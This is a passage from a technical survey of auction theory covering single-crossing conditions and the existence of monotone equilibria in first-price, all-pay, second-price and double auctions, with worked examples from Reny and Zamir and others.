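A bidder with value v who wins with a bid of b gets utility V(v − b), which is log-supermodular in v and b exactly when ln V is concave. A moderately risk-loving bidder with V(x) = x² satisfies this condition, because ln V is then 2 ln x. But suppose that gains of 1, 2 and 3 give utilities of 1, 2 and 10, and that a bid of 1 wins with probability 0.3 and a bid of 2 with probability 0.75. With a value of 3, the bidder's expected utility is 0.6 from bidding 1 and 0.75 from bidding 2. With a value of 4, it is 3 from bidding 1 and 1.5 from bidding 2. The bidder therefore bids less when the value is higher, because the utility of the largest gain outweighs the lower chance of winning.

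In an all-pay auction the payoff is

[V(t − b) − V(−b)]H(b) + V(−b).

The bidder's expected payoff rises with t at the rate V′(t − b)H(b). If the bidder is risk-averse, V′(t − b) rises with b, because a higher bid leaves the winner with less money and makes each extra dollar of value worth more. H(b) also rises with b, so the payoff is supermodular. If the bidder is risk-loving, V′(t − b) falls with b and can outweigh the increase in H, so the payoff may not be supermodular.

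The same reasoning covers a pay-your-bid auction for several units in which each bidder wants one. The payoff is V(t − b)H(b), as in the first-price auction, but with a different H. Independence matters more here because the rule that allocates several units is not log-supermodular, so the standard argument for affiliated types would not apply if H also depended on t. Bidders who want several units raise further problems.

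### Dependent types when only the winner pays

With affiliated private values, the payoff in a first-price auction is

V(t − b) · Pr(win with b | t).

If ln V is concave, both factors are log-supermodular, as in the risk-neutral case, so the SCC holds.

With a common value z, a bidder who knew z would expect

V(z − b) · Pr(win with b | z).

If z is below the higher of two bids, raising the bid from the lower to the higher can only hurt the bidder, because winning with the higher bid means a loss. If z is above both bids, the expression is log-supermodular, so the gain from the higher bid can change sign only from negative to positive. The gain therefore has the weak single-crossing property in z. Since z is a single variable affiliated with the bidder's type, the method for averaging over one unknown variable completes the proof. With two bidders and general affiliated values, the rival's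 type takes the place of z.

### Two pricing games

In Bertrand competition, firms sell identical products and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. If a firm has unit cost c and charges p, its expected profit is

(p − c)D(p) · Pr(p is the lowest price | c),

where D is market demand. This is a first-price auction in reverse, with a low cost as the high type and a low price as the high bid. When demand falls with the price, (p − c)D(p) is both supermodular and log-supermodular, which is all that the first-price proof requires of the payoff from winning. So all four versions of the assumptions carry over, including common uncertainty about input prices. The model also describes a procurement auction in which the buyer orders less when the winning price is higher.

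Varian introduced the other pricing game in 1980 to explain why shops charge different prices for the same product. Some customers are captive and buy from one firm, while others buy wherever the price is lowest. A firm's expected profit is

(p − c)[D_C(p) + D_S(p) · Pr(p is the lowest price)],

where D_C is demand from captive customers and D_S is demand from price-sensitive ones. In Varian's equilibrium the firms randomise, which he interpreted as a theory of sales. If costs are private information and independent, each firm can instead choose its price according to its cost.

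The expression in square brackets is the number of units the firm expects to sell. An extra dollar of unit cost lowers profit by this number of dollars. At a higher price the firm sells fewer units, so an increase in cost lowers its profit by less. Suppose a firm sells 28 units on average at a price of 4 and 16 at a price of 5. With a unit cost of 1 it earns 84 at the lower price and 64 at the higher one. With a unit cost of 3 it earns 28 and 32, so the high-cost firm charges more.

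Theorem 7 requires independent types for this game because a firm that cuts its price gives up revenue from captive customers whether or not it attracts the others. Dependent types are a problem in the all-pay auction for the same reason, since bidders pay their bids whether or not they win.

### All-pay auctions with dependent types

In one example, two bidders each value a prize at 1.0 or 1.2. Both values are 1.0 with probability 27/35 and both are 1.2 with probability 2/35. Each of the two mixed cases has probability 3/35. These values are affiliated. A bidder with value 1.0 assigns probability 0.9 to the rival's value being 1.0, while a bidder with value 1.2 assigns it probability 0.6.

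Suppose the rival uses a monotone strategy, bidding 0.7 with the lower value and 0.9 with the higher one. A bid of 0.8 then beats the rival only when the rival has the lower value.

| Own value | Chance of winning with 0.8 | All-pay payoff | First-price payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.24 |

In the all-pay auction, the bidder with value 1.0 prefers a bid of 0.8 to a bid of zero, while the bidder with value 1.2 prefers zero, so the single-crossing condition (SCC) fails. The bidder with the higher value wins less often in both the all-pay and first-price auctions. In the first-price auction, this bidder also pays less often, but all-pay bidders pay 0.8 whether they win or lose.

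Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found a condition that excludes such cases when bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral. Let x be a bidder's type and y the highest type among the rivals. Write v(x, y) for the bidder's expected value given both, and f(y | x) for the density of y given x. The condition is that, for every y,

v(x, y) f(y | x)

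rises with x. A higher type can make a given strongest rival less likely, but its effect on the value must outweigh this. In the example with two values, the corresponding product for a rival with value 1.0 falls from 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90 to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72.

To see why this is the right condition, suppose all rivals use the same strictly increasing strategy. If a bidder of type x raises the bid from what type y₁ would bid to what type y₂ would bid, the bidder also wins when the strongest rival's type is between y₁ and y₂. These extra wins have an expected value equal to the integral of v(x, y)f(y | x) over that range. The extra payment is the same for every x, so under this condition the gain from the higher bid rises with x.

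The equilibrium bid has an explicit formula. If types start at 0, a bidder of type x bids

α(x) = ∫₀ˣ v(y, y) f(y | y) dy.

For the proof, suppose that a bidder of type x bids α(z), as though the type were z. The expected payoff is

∫₀ᶻ [v(x, y) f(y | x) − v(y, y) f(y | y)] dy.

The condition implies that the integrand is positive when y is below x and negative when y is above x, so the integral is largest at z = x.

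In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, two bidders have types x and y between 0 and 1, with joint density (4/5)(1 + xy). If each bidder's value equals their own type, the product is 2x(1 + xy)/(2 + x), which rises with x. The formula gives a bid of about 0.120 for type 0.5 and 0.557 for type 1. With independent uniform types, the bids would be 0.125 and 0.5.

The war of attrition needs a stronger condition. In its sealed-bid form, losers pay their own bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Krishna and Morgan's condition for this game replaces the density f(y | x) with the hazard rate f(y | x)/(1 − F(y | x)), where F is the distribution function of y. A higher type makes strong rivals more likely, which raises 1 − F, so the hazard rate falls faster than the density. The war of attrition also has infinitely many equilibria, while Amann and Leininger (1996) proved that a class of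 all-pay auctions with two asymmetric bidders has exactly one.

Later papers extended the existence result to asymmetric bidders with dependent types. Lu and Parreiras (2017) gave conditions under which an all-pay auction with two such bidders has a unique monotone equilibrium. They also found that, if each bidder's own type distribution is held fixed, the correlation between types affects how much the bidders bid in this equilibrium but not who wins.

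Prokopovych and Yannelis (2023), in *On monotone pure-strategy Bayesian-Nash equilibria of a generalized contest*, allow any number of bidders, who may differ from one another. Their main condition is that the product of a bidder's value and the conditional density of all the rivals' types never falls as the bidder's own type rises. If the value doesn't depend on bids and the cost depends only on the bidder's own bid, this condition gives increasing differences. They remark that affiliation alone is not much help in contests. A contestant who pays win or lose needs to know how the difference between winning chances changes, whereas affiliation controls how their ratio changes.

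Their theorem also covers contests in which the highest effort need not win. In a Tullock contest, for example, a contestant's chance of winning can equal their share of total effort. Payoffs then jump only when nobody makes any effort. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium Existence in (Almost Continuous) Contests* (Haimanko, 2020) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in generalised Tullock contests, where each contestant's chance of winning is strictly concave in their own effort.

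### Equilibria in which the lower type can win

When the condition for all-pay auctions fails, an equilibrium may still exist, but a lower type can outbid a higher one. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, analysed auctions with any number of symmetric bidders, each of whom has a low or high type. Each type has positive probability, so bidders randomise. An equilibrium is monotone here if a high type never bids less than a low type.

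Let p_L and p_H be the probabilities that a low and a high type assign to having no high-type rival, and let V_L and V_H be their expected values in that case. The auction has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, which is monotone if and only if

V_H p_H ≥ V_L p_L.

The example with values 1.0 and 1.2 fails this test because 0.72 is less than 0.90. In a monotone equilibrium, bidders with value 1.0 would spread their bids between 0 and 0.90, so a bidder with value 1.2 would have to bid at least 0.90. But a bid of 0.90 would beat only a rival with value 1.0 and earn 0.72 − 0.90 = −0.18, so bidding zero would be better.

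We can calculate the actual equilibrium. Let F_L(b) and F_H(b) be the probabilities that a rival with the lower or higher value bids less than b. Both kinds of bidder use bids close to zero, which almost never win, so both must earn zero from every bid they use. Where their bids overlap, this means

0.9F_L(b) + 0.1F_H(b) = b,

1.2[0.6F_L(b) + 0.4F_H(b)] = b.

The solution is F_L(b) = 19b/18 and F_H(b) = b/2. Bidders with value 1.0 bid up to 18/19, or about 0.95. Bidders with value 1.2 bid in the same range with probability 9/19, and otherwise bid between 0.95 and 1.2. When the two values differ, the bidder with the lower value wins about 24% of the time.

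Every bidder earns zero on average in this equilibrium, and Chi and colleagues show that the same is true of every non-monotone equilibrium in their model. In a monotone equilibrium, a high type earns V_H p_H − V_L p_L.

With a common value, the equilibrium always becomes non-monotone once there are enough bidders. One bidder's type then has little effect on the estimated value, so V_H and V_L are almost equal, but a low type still assigns a higher probability than a high type does to having no high-type rivals. With private values, the result depends on whether the difference in values outweighs the difference in beliefs.

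The loss of monotonicity also affects revenue. With two bidders, an all-pay auction still raises more revenue than a first- or second-price auction. With private values and many bidders, the ranking reverses in the non-monotone case because bidders with low values still sometimes win.

With more types, the equilibria become more complicated, and a single type may randomise over several separate intervals of bids. *Two bidder all pay auctions with interdependent valuations* (Rentschler and Turocy, 2016) shows how to construct all symmetric equilibria for two bidders with finitely many types. *An Analysis of the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Common Values* studies a common-value version where the prize's value is either high or low. It finds several symmetric equilibria when monotonicity fails, but each type earns the same in all of them.

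### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder can do no better than to bid their value, whatever rivals do, because their bid determines only whether they win, not the price they pay. This strategy is monotone, so a monotone equilibrium exists without any assumption about risk attitudes or dependence between types.

The SCC can still fail. Suppose a rival bids 0.4 with a low type and 0.9 with a high type. A bidder with value 0.5 believes the rival's type is low with probability 0.9, while a bidder with value 0.6 believes this with probability 0.3. A bid of 0.3 always loses and earns 0, while a bid of 1.0 always wins. The higher bid has an expected payoff of 0.05 at value 0.5 and −0.15 at value 0.6, so only the bidder with the lower value prefers it to the losing bid, which violates the SCC. The failure is harmless because both bidders do better still by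 bidding their values.

With interdependent values, no bid is optimal against everything. If bidders are symmetric and types affiliated, Milgrom and Weber's model has a monotone equilibrium in which a bidder of type x bids v(x, x), the expected value when the strongest rival has the same type. If bidders differ, such an equilibrium may not exist. Reny and Zamir show this with three bidders:

- Bidder 1's type is 1 or 2, and the object is worth the sum of bidder 1's and bidder 2's types to bidder 1.
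- Bidder 2's type is 0 or 4 and is also bidder 2's value. It is independent of the other types, and is 0 with a probability p between 2/3 and 1.
- Bidder 3's type is 0 or 3 and is also bidder 3's value. It is 0 when bidder 1's type is 1, and 3 when bidder 1's type is 2. The two cases are equally likely.

Bidders 2 and 3 have private values, so their only undominated strategy is to bid their value. Bidder 1 always wins by bidding slightly more than 4, and pays the higher of the other two bids.

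| Bidder 1's type | Bidder 2's type | Bidder 1's value | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With type 1, bidder 1 gains from every win and should therefore bid more than 4. With type 2, a bid above 4 has an expected payoff of −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, which is negative because p exceeds 2/3 (for p = 0.8, it is −0.4). A bid between 3 and 4 is worse, since it wins only when bidder 2's type is 0. Bidder 1 therefore does best to bid less than 3 and lose. The bid falls from above 4 to below 3 as the type rises from 1 to 2, so no monotone equilibrium in undominated strategies exists.

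The higher type adds only 1 to bidder 1's value, but it comes with a bid of 3 from bidder 3. Bidder 1 wants to win only when bidder 2's type is 4, but any bid high enough to win then also wins when bidder 2's type is 0. The types in the example are discrete, but Reny and Zamir note that one can easily smooth them so that the example satisfies all the assumptions of their existence theorem for first-price auctions.

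The restriction to undominated strategies is necessary. If bidder 2 always bids 10 and the others always stay out, nobody can gain by deviating, and these constant strategies are monotone. But bidder 2 takes a pointless risk by bidding 10 for an object worth at most 4.

### Double auctions

Double auctions also have an uninteresting monotone equilibrium, in which no one trades. If all values lie between 0 and 1, every buyer can bid 0 and every seller can ask for 1, and no trader can then gain by changing only their own bid or asking price. A useful existence theorem therefore has to show that an equilibrium with trade exists. Theorem 1 does not show this, even with independent private values, because the equilibrium it provides may be the one without trade.

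In *Existence of Equilibrium in Large Double Auctions*, Fudenberg, Mobius and Szeidl (2004) proved that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists in large markets with correlated private values. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one. All traders submit bids, and with n sellers the price is a weighted average of the nth and (n + 1)th highest bids. Values are independent given some common variable, such as the general state of demand. In a small market, best replies may not be monotone, because a buyer's value carries information about the other traders' bids.

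A buyer with value v who considers raising a bid of b weighs two effects. A slightly higher bid may bring an additional trade worth v − b, but it also raises the price if the buyer's own bid helps to set it. At the best bid,

(v − b) r(b, v) = κR(b, v).

Here r is the density, at b, of the competing bid the buyer must beat, R is the probability that the buyer's bid helps to set the price, and κ is the weight of that bid in the price. In a large market a single bid rarely affects the price, so buyers bid close to their values. With N traders, the gap between bid and value is of order 1/N.

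A large market also restores monotonicity. A buyer with a higher value gains more from an additional trade, which is a reason to bid more. The higher value also changes the buyer's beliefs about the others, which may be a reason to bid less. But the effect of beliefs is proportional to v − b, the difference between the buyer's value and bid, which shrinks to zero as the market grows, while the direct effect remains. The proof requires beliefs to change smoothly with the value, but not affiliation.

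Fudenberg and colleagues deal with ties by first adding small random disturbances to the price, which makes payoffs continuous. They then find an equilibrium among increasing strategies close to truthful bidding and let the disturbances shrink to zero. In this equilibrium, all buyers use the same strategy, and all sellers use another.

Reny and Perry (2006) obtained a similar result for interdependent values, with prices on a grid. In their large double auctions, the monotone equilibria approach a rational expectations equilibrium, in which the price clears the market and traders use it to infer the object's value. The single-crossing property fails in this model. Barelli and Govindan (2024), in *Existence of monotone equilibria in large double auctions*, explain that a trader may have no monotone best reply because tied traders face rationing.

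Barelli and Govindan give a shorter proof that starts with infinitely many traders, where one can write down a monotone equilibrium with trade directly. They then use degree theory to show that large finite markets have an equilibrium nearby. Degree theory assigns an integer to the solutions of an equation. If the integer is not zero, a small change in the equation cannot make all the solutions disappear. In the simplest case, a curve that crosses the horizontal axis still crosses it after a small shift, but a curve that only touches the axis may no longer meet it.

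They prove that for every sufficiently small bid increment, a monotone equilibrium with trade exists once the number of traders is large enough. Reny and Perry had proved this only for most small increments, and had assumed that values are private at the boundary of the model. Both proofs rely on symmetry among the traders. Barelli, Govindan and Wilson showed that if traders can differ without restriction, even very large auctions may not come close to the rational expectations outcome.

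Other results cover small markets with independent private values. Williams (1991) proved that an equilibrium exists in a double auction whose pricing rule leads sellers to ask for exactly their own value. In *On nondegenerate equilibria of double auctions with several buyers*, Prokopovych and Yannelis (2021) study one seller facing several non-identical buyers. Under strict monotonicity conditions, they find a monotone equilibrium with trade as the limit of a sequence of strategies and apply the result to risk-averse bidders.

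## First-price auctions with three or more asymmetric bidders

Companies bidding for offshore oil often differ in their costs and information. Their estimates are likely to be affiliated, and each company would revise its own if it saw the others'. Athey (2001) mentions US offshore leases as auctions with reserve prices and asymmetric bidders, but her results cover general affiliated values only for two bidders. She noted that with three or more, the existence of an equilibrium would follow immediately under any conditions that guarantee the SCC. Reny and Zamir showed that the SCC can fail in this case, but proved that a monotone equilibrium still exists.

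Applied work depends on whether an equilibrium exists. Outside a few special cases, asymmetric bidders' equilibrium bids have no explicit formula, so economists use first-order conditions instead, which describe bidding only if the auction has an equilibrium.

Earlier proofs assumed two bidders, symmetric bidders, independent types, private values, or a common value. With two bidders, each is uncertain only about the other's type. When symmetric bidders all use the same strategy, only the highest rival type determines whether a bid wins. Asymmetric rivals use different strategies, so a bidder facing two of them must consider both their types. A higher type for one rival can make a higher bid more or less attractive, depending on the other rival's type.

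Reny and Zamir give two examples, both with three bidders and the same distribution of types. The types t₁ and t₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. If t₁ is at most ½, t₃ is also uniform. If t₁ is above ½, t₃ is twice as likely to be above ½ as below it. The three types are affiliated. A type is "low" if it is below ½ and "high" if it is above. The object's value to bidder 1 depends only on whether t₂ and t₃ are low or high. Adding a tiny multiple of t₁ would make the value rise strictly with bidder 1's own type without changing the conclusions.

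### Two bids that both lose money

In the first example, bidders 2 and 3 use strictly increasing strategies, bidding 5 at type ½ and 6 at type 1. Bidder 1 compares bidding 5, which wins only if both rivals have low types, with bidding 6, which always wins.

| Rivals' types | Value to bidder 1 | Gain from bidding 6 instead of 5 | Probability if t₁ is low | Probability if t₁ is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
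| Both low | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only t₃ high | 2 | −4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only t₂ high | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both high | 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

With a low type, bidder 1 expects a payoff of −1 from either bid and is indifferent. With a high type, bidder 1 expects −5/6 from bidding 6 and −2/3 from bidding 5, and so strictly prefers the lower bid. The SCC fails because it requires the higher bid to remain at least as good when the type rises.

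A high t₁ makes a high t₃ more likely, and a high t₃ is on balance a reason to bid 5 rather than 6. If t₂ is high, the gain from the higher bid increases from 2 to 3 when t₃ rises. If t₂ is low, the gain falls from −1 to −4, because the higher bid now buys an object worth 2 for 6, while the lower bid doesn't buy it. The average gain is therefore ½ when t₃ is low and −½ when it is high.

Both bids lose money whatever bidder 1's type, so bidder 1 would do better to stay out.

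### A tie that lowers the best bid

In the second example, both bids make sense. The object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if t₂ is high and nothing if t₂ is low. Bidders 2 and 3 bid 0 with a low type and 120 with a high type, and bidder 1 may bid 0, 120 or 167. A bid of 0 earns nothing, because it can win only when the object is worthless.

| Rivals' types | Payoff from 167 | Chance of winning with 120 | Payoff from 120 |
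|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | −167 | 1 | −120 |
| Only t₃ high | −167 | 1/2 | −60 |
| Only t₂ high | 169 | 1/2 | 108 |
| Both high | 169 | 1/3 | 72 |

The probabilities of the four cases are the same as before. A bid of 167 earns 1 on average whether t₁ is low or high, because t₁ carries no information about t₂. A bid of 120 earns 0 if t₁ is low and 2 if it is high. Bidder 1's best bid therefore falls from 167 to 120 as t₁ rises.

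This time the cause is the lottery among tied bidders. When the object is worthless, a bid of 120 from bidder 3 halves bidder 1's chance of winning it, which saves bidder 1 an expected 60. When the object is valuable, bidder 1 already ties with bidder 2, so bidder 3's bid reduces bidder 1's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3, which costs an expected 36. A high t₃ therefore helps a bidder who bids 120, and a high t₁ makes a high t₃ more likely.

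The reversal disappears if bidder 1's middle bid changes slightly. If the middle bid is 121 instead of 120, it always wins and earns 47 with either type. If it is 119, it wins only when the object is worthless, so bidder 1 bids 167 with either type.

### The weaker condition and the theorem

Reny and Zamir prove that the SCC can fail in their model only in these two ways. Call a bid individually rational for a type if its interim payoff is not negative, so that the bidder does at least as well as by staying out. Suppose that all rivals use monotone strategies, and compare two bids neither of which ties for the win with positive probability. Reny and Zamir's condition, the individually rational tieless single-crossing condition, has two parts:

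- If the higher bid is individually rational for some type and at least as good as the lower one, it stays at least as good as the lower one for every higher type.
- If the lower bid is individually rational for some type and at least as good as the higher one, it stays at least as good as the higher one for every lower type.

Without the conditions about ties and individual rationality, this would be the SCC. Reny and Zamir add that only ties at the lower of the two bids have to be excluded. They thought this refinement might help determine whether every equilibrium is monotone, a question McAdams (2007) took up in *Monotonicity in asymmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*.

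Their main result, Theorem 2.1, is that a first-price auction with any number of bidders and a continuum of bids has a monotone equilibrium under the following assumptions. Let uᵢ(bᵢ, t) be bidder i's payoff from winning with the bid bᵢ when t is the list of all bidders' types. A losing bidder's payoff is zero.

- The payoff uᵢ is continuous in the bid and, for each bid, bounded over all types.
- Winning with a sufficiently high bid is a loss for every list of types.
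- The payoff rises strictly with the bidder's own type and never falls when another bidder's type rises.
- For any two bids, the difference uᵢ(higher bid, t) − uᵢ(lower bid, t) never falls when any type rises.
- The types are affiliated, and their joint density is positive everywhere on the cube [0, 1]ᴺ, where N is the number of bidders.

The fourth assumption limits how much more a higher payment can hurt a bidder with good news than one with bad news. It holds for a risk-neutral bidder who pays their bid, because the extra payment lowers utility by the same amount at every type. It also holds for risk-averse bidders. For example, if utility is the square root of the gain, raising the winning bid from 1 to 4 lowers the utility of a bidder with value 5 by 1, and that of a bidder with value 10 by only about 0.55. The assumption fails for risk-loving bidders, so Theorem 2.1 does not cover Athey's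 result for mildly risk-loving bidders with affiliated private values. The theorem also does not cover her results for all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders pay too.

The theorem allows reserve prices to differ between bidders. It also allows the winner to pay an amount other than their bid, as long as that amount does not depend on anyone else's bid. With small changes, the proof covers auctions whose rules favour some bidders, for example by counting a small firm's bid as 5% higher than it is.

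The assumption that good news for a rival is never bad news for the bidder is essential. Suppose two bidders have independent uniform types and each values the object at 5 plus their own type minus four times the rival's type. Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame (2002) showed that this auction has no equilibrium without a special tie-breaking rule. The example with values (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0) showed that, for bids on a grid, affiliation cannot simply be dropped either.

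### Why the weaker condition holds

Bidder 1 chooses between a lower bid b_L and a higher bid b_H against two rivals with strictly increasing strategies. If either rival bids more than b_H, then b_L and b_H both lose, so the choice doesn't matter. The remaining combinations of rival types fall into four cells.

| Cell | Rivals' bids | Gain from b_H instead of b_L |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | Both below b_L | u₁(b_H, t) − u₁(b_L, t) |
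| A₁ | Only bidder 2's between b_L and b_H | u₁(b_H, t) |
| A₂ | Only bidder 3's between b_L and b_H | u₁(b_H, t) |
| A₃ | Both between b_L and b_H | u₁(b_H, t) |

The density is positive everywhere, so these cells have positive total probability at every t₁. The expected gain from the higher bid therefore has the same sign as the average gain over the four cells. Single crossing follows if this average never falls as t₁ rises.

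A theorem Milgrom and Weber proved in 1982 comes close to giving this result. If a function of affiliated types is nondecreasing in each type, then its expected value, conditional on each type lying in a given interval, is nondecreasing in the endpoints of those intervals. An interval can be a single point, such as bidder 1's own type, which bidder 1 knows.

The gain in the table rises with the rivals' types inside each cell, but it can fall at the border of A₀. When one rival's bid passes b_L, the gain changes from u₁(b_H, t) − u₁(b_L, t) to u₁(b_H, t), so it drops whenever u₁(b_L, t) is negative. This is why the gain fell from −1 to −4 in the first example.

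Individual rationality ensures that these drops cancel out on average, though it does not remove them. Suppose that types are independent and uniform, that the object is worth 20t₃ to bidder 1, and that each rival bids less than 4 if its type is below ½ and between 4 and 5 if its type is above ½. A bid of 4 wins when both rivals' types are below ½. The object is then worth 5 on average, so the bid is individually rational. Now suppose that t₂ rises above ½ while t₃ stays fixed below ½.

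| t₃ | Value | Gain from 5 instead of 4, t₂ just below ½ | Gain, t₂ just above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 0.4 | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| Average over t₃ below ½ | 5 | −1 | 0 |

The gain falls for some values of t₃, but its average over the cell rises.

In general, the bid b_L wins exactly when the rivals' types are in A₀. If it is individually rational for bidder 1's higher type, the average of u₁(b_L, t) over A₀ is at least zero at that type. For the cells A₁ and A₂ this gives

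E[u₁(b_H, t) − u₁(b_L, t) | A₀] ≤ E[u₁(b_H, t) | A₀] ≤ E[u₁(b_H, t) | Aₖ].

The second inequality comes from Milgrom and Weber's theorem, because the rivals' types are higher in Aₖ than in A₀. By the same theorem, the average in A₃ is at least as large as the averages in A₁ and A₂.

Reny and Zamir call a function cellwise nondecreasing if it never falls within a cell and its average never falls from a lower cell to a higher one. They extend Milgrom and Weber's theorem to such functions by splitting the effect of raising bidder 1's type into two stages. They first hold the probabilities of the cells fixed and change only the averages inside them. By the original theorem, none of these averages can fall. They then replace the function in each cell with its new average and let the probabilities change. The new function is a step function that never falls from a lower cell to a higher one, so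 by the original theorem, the shift of probability towards higher cells cannot reduce the overall average.

With more rivals, there is one cell for each set of rivals who bid at least b_L, and the argument is the same.

The argument so far assumes that b_L is individually rational for the higher type. If it is not, only the first part of the condition needs checking, because the second part applies only when b_L is individually rational for that type. The first part assumes that b_H is individually rational for the lower type. By Milgrom and Weber's theorem, the average payoff from winning with b_H cannot fall as bidder 1's type rises, so b_H is also individually rational for the higher type. The higher type therefore prefers b_H to b_L, which loses money.

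### Bid grids with no common bids

On a finite grid, Athey uses the SCC only to show that a bidder's best bids rise with the type in the strong set order, so the SCC can fail for bids that are never best replies. A bidder can always stay out and earn zero, so every best reply is individually rational. Failures like the one with bids of 5 and 6 are therefore harmless.

Reny and Zamir exclude ties by giving each bidder a separate grid of bids. Bidder 1 might be allowed to bid 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and so on, bidder 2 to bid 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and so on, and bidder 3 to bid 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and so on. The only action the bidders share is staying out. Every other bid is "serious", and no two bidders can make the same serious bid.

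The weaker condition ensures that best bids on such grids rise with the bidder's type in the strong set order, and the rest of Athey's argument then gives a monotone equilibrium. The argument would fail on a common grid, because in the example with bids of 120 and 167 the best bid falls as the type rises.

Reny and Zamir also follow Athey in forcing the lowest types to stay out, so that every serious bid has a positive probability of winning. On the nth grid, these are the types below 1/n.

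### Excluding ties in the limit

As the grids become finer, Helly's theorem again gives a subsequence along which the equilibrium strategies converge to monotone strategies. But two bidders' bids can still converge to the same number when their grids are separate, as the bids of 0.40 and 0.40 + h did on a common grid.

Reny and Zamir deal with this by tracking each bidder's chance of winning as the grids get finer. On every grid, bidder i's chance of winning never falls with i's own type and never rises with a rival's type, because all strategies are monotone. Helly's theorem extends to functions of several variables with this property, so along a subsequence of grids, i's chance of winning converges to a limit αᵢ(t) for almost every list of types t.

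The functions αᵢ act as a surrogate tie-breaking rule. If they, rather than the lottery, decided ties in the limit, each type's payoff would equal the limit of its payoffs on the grids. In the example with bids of 0.40 and 0.40 + h, the surrogate rule awards every tie to the bidder who bids 0.40 + h on the grids.

The rest of the proof shows that there are no ties for the rule to decide. Take a type of bidder i that makes a serious bid b in the limit. Let H be the event that no rival bids more than b, and write u for i's payoff from winning with b. Then the limit of the type's payoffs on the grids is

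Pr(H) E[uαᵢ | H] ≤ Pr(H) E[u | H] E[αᵢ | H] ≤ Pr(H) E[u | H].

The left inequality holds because higher rival types raise u and lower αᵢ, so the two cannot be positively correlated when types are affiliated. The right inequality holds because αᵢ is at most 1 and E[u | H] is not negative. E[u | H] is not negative because the lowest types are forced not to participate, so every serious bid on the grids sometimes wins, and a bidder would not make a bid that lost money on average.

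The rightmost expression is what bidder i could earn in the limit by bidding slightly more than b and beating every rival who bids b. It cannot exceed the limit of the payoffs on the grids, because otherwise some nearby bid would be a profitable deviation on a fine enough grid. So all three expressions are equal.

Because u rises strictly with i's own type, E[u | H] is strictly positive for almost every type with a chance of winning. Equality then requires E[αᵢ | H] = 1, so bidder i wins whenever no rival bids more. If two bidders tied for the highest bid with positive probability, each would have to win for certain, which is impossible because their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1. Such ties therefore have probability zero. The payoffs are then continuous at the limiting strategies for almost every type, and the limit is an equilibrium.

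### The role of the lottery

The proof must also consider deviations to a bid at which rivals have mass points. A bidder who likes winning at such a bid would obviously like to win the ties as well if values are private, but this is less clear if values are interdependent, because winning lowers the bidder's estimate of the object's value. A bidder who outbids the tie wins for certain even when only one rival made the tied bid, and having only one tied rival suggests that the others have low types.

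Breaking ties by a fair lottery solves the problem. A tied bidder wins half the time against one tied rival but only a third of the time against two, so outbidding them adds a larger share of the cases in which many rivals bid high and the object is likely to be valuable. In the example with the common bid of 120, tying earns 0 or 2, while a bid just above 120 earns almost 48. Reny and Zamir note that any tie-breaking rule works if a top bidder's chance of winning never rises when rivals bid more.

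Other tie-breaking rules can sustain ties. Suppose that two bidders have independent uniform types, that each values the object at the *other's* type, and that a tie goes to the bidder with the higher value. Then both bidders always bidding ½ is an equilibrium. A bidder of type t wins when the rival's type is above t, for an expected payoff of t(1 − t)/2. A higher bid would always win, but the object is worth only ½ on average, so the bidder would lose money on average. Reny and Zamir use this example to correct a footnote by Maskin and Riley, which suggested that their argument against ties works for every tie-breaking rule.

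The same example shows why the theorem requires payoffs to rise strictly with a bidder's own type. If a fair coin decides the tie, always bidding ½ is still an equilibrium, in which everyone earns zero on average. But if each bidder's own type t adds a small amount δt to the value, tying at ½ earns δt/2 on average, while a slightly higher bid earns almost δt. Every bidder with a type above zero then wants to outbid the rival, so always bidding ½ is no longer an equilibrium.

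In *On monotone approximate and exact equilibria of an asymmetric first-price auction*, Prokopovych and Yannelis (2019) study the same setting without requiring values to rise strictly with a bidder's own type. They use single crossing without ties to prove that there are approximate monotone equilibria, where no bidder can gain more than a small amount by deviating. They then give two sets of conditions under which sequences of these equilibria lead to exact ones.

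He and colleagues show that a first-price auction with affiliated private values has a monotone equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes by the bidders. Some monotone equilibria are not robust in this way, such as one in the two-action game discussed earlier.

### When types have two dimensions

Theorem 2.1 assumes that a single number describes each bidder's private information. Reny and Zamir give an example with private values and two-component types in which the only equilibrium is not monotone.

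The example has three independent random variables. X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is uniformly distributed on the two intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Bidder 1 knows X and Y and values the object at 6X. Bidders 2 and 3 both know Y and Z. They value the object at 7 if Y = 1 and Z is at least 2, and at Z otherwise. A referee suggested interpreting this as bidders spying on one another. Bidder 1 originally knows only X, bidder 2 knows Y and bidder 3 knows Z. Bidder 1 then finds out Y, and bidders 2 and 3 find out each other's information.

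Bidders 2 and 3 have the same value and both know it. Each would outbid the other at any lower price, so both bid their full value. If X = 0, bidder 1 has no use for the object and bids low enough to lose. If X = 1, bidder 1's best bid depends on Y.

| Bidder 1's bid when X = 1 | Payoff if Y = 0 | Payoff if Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 |
| Just above 7 | About −1 | About −1 |

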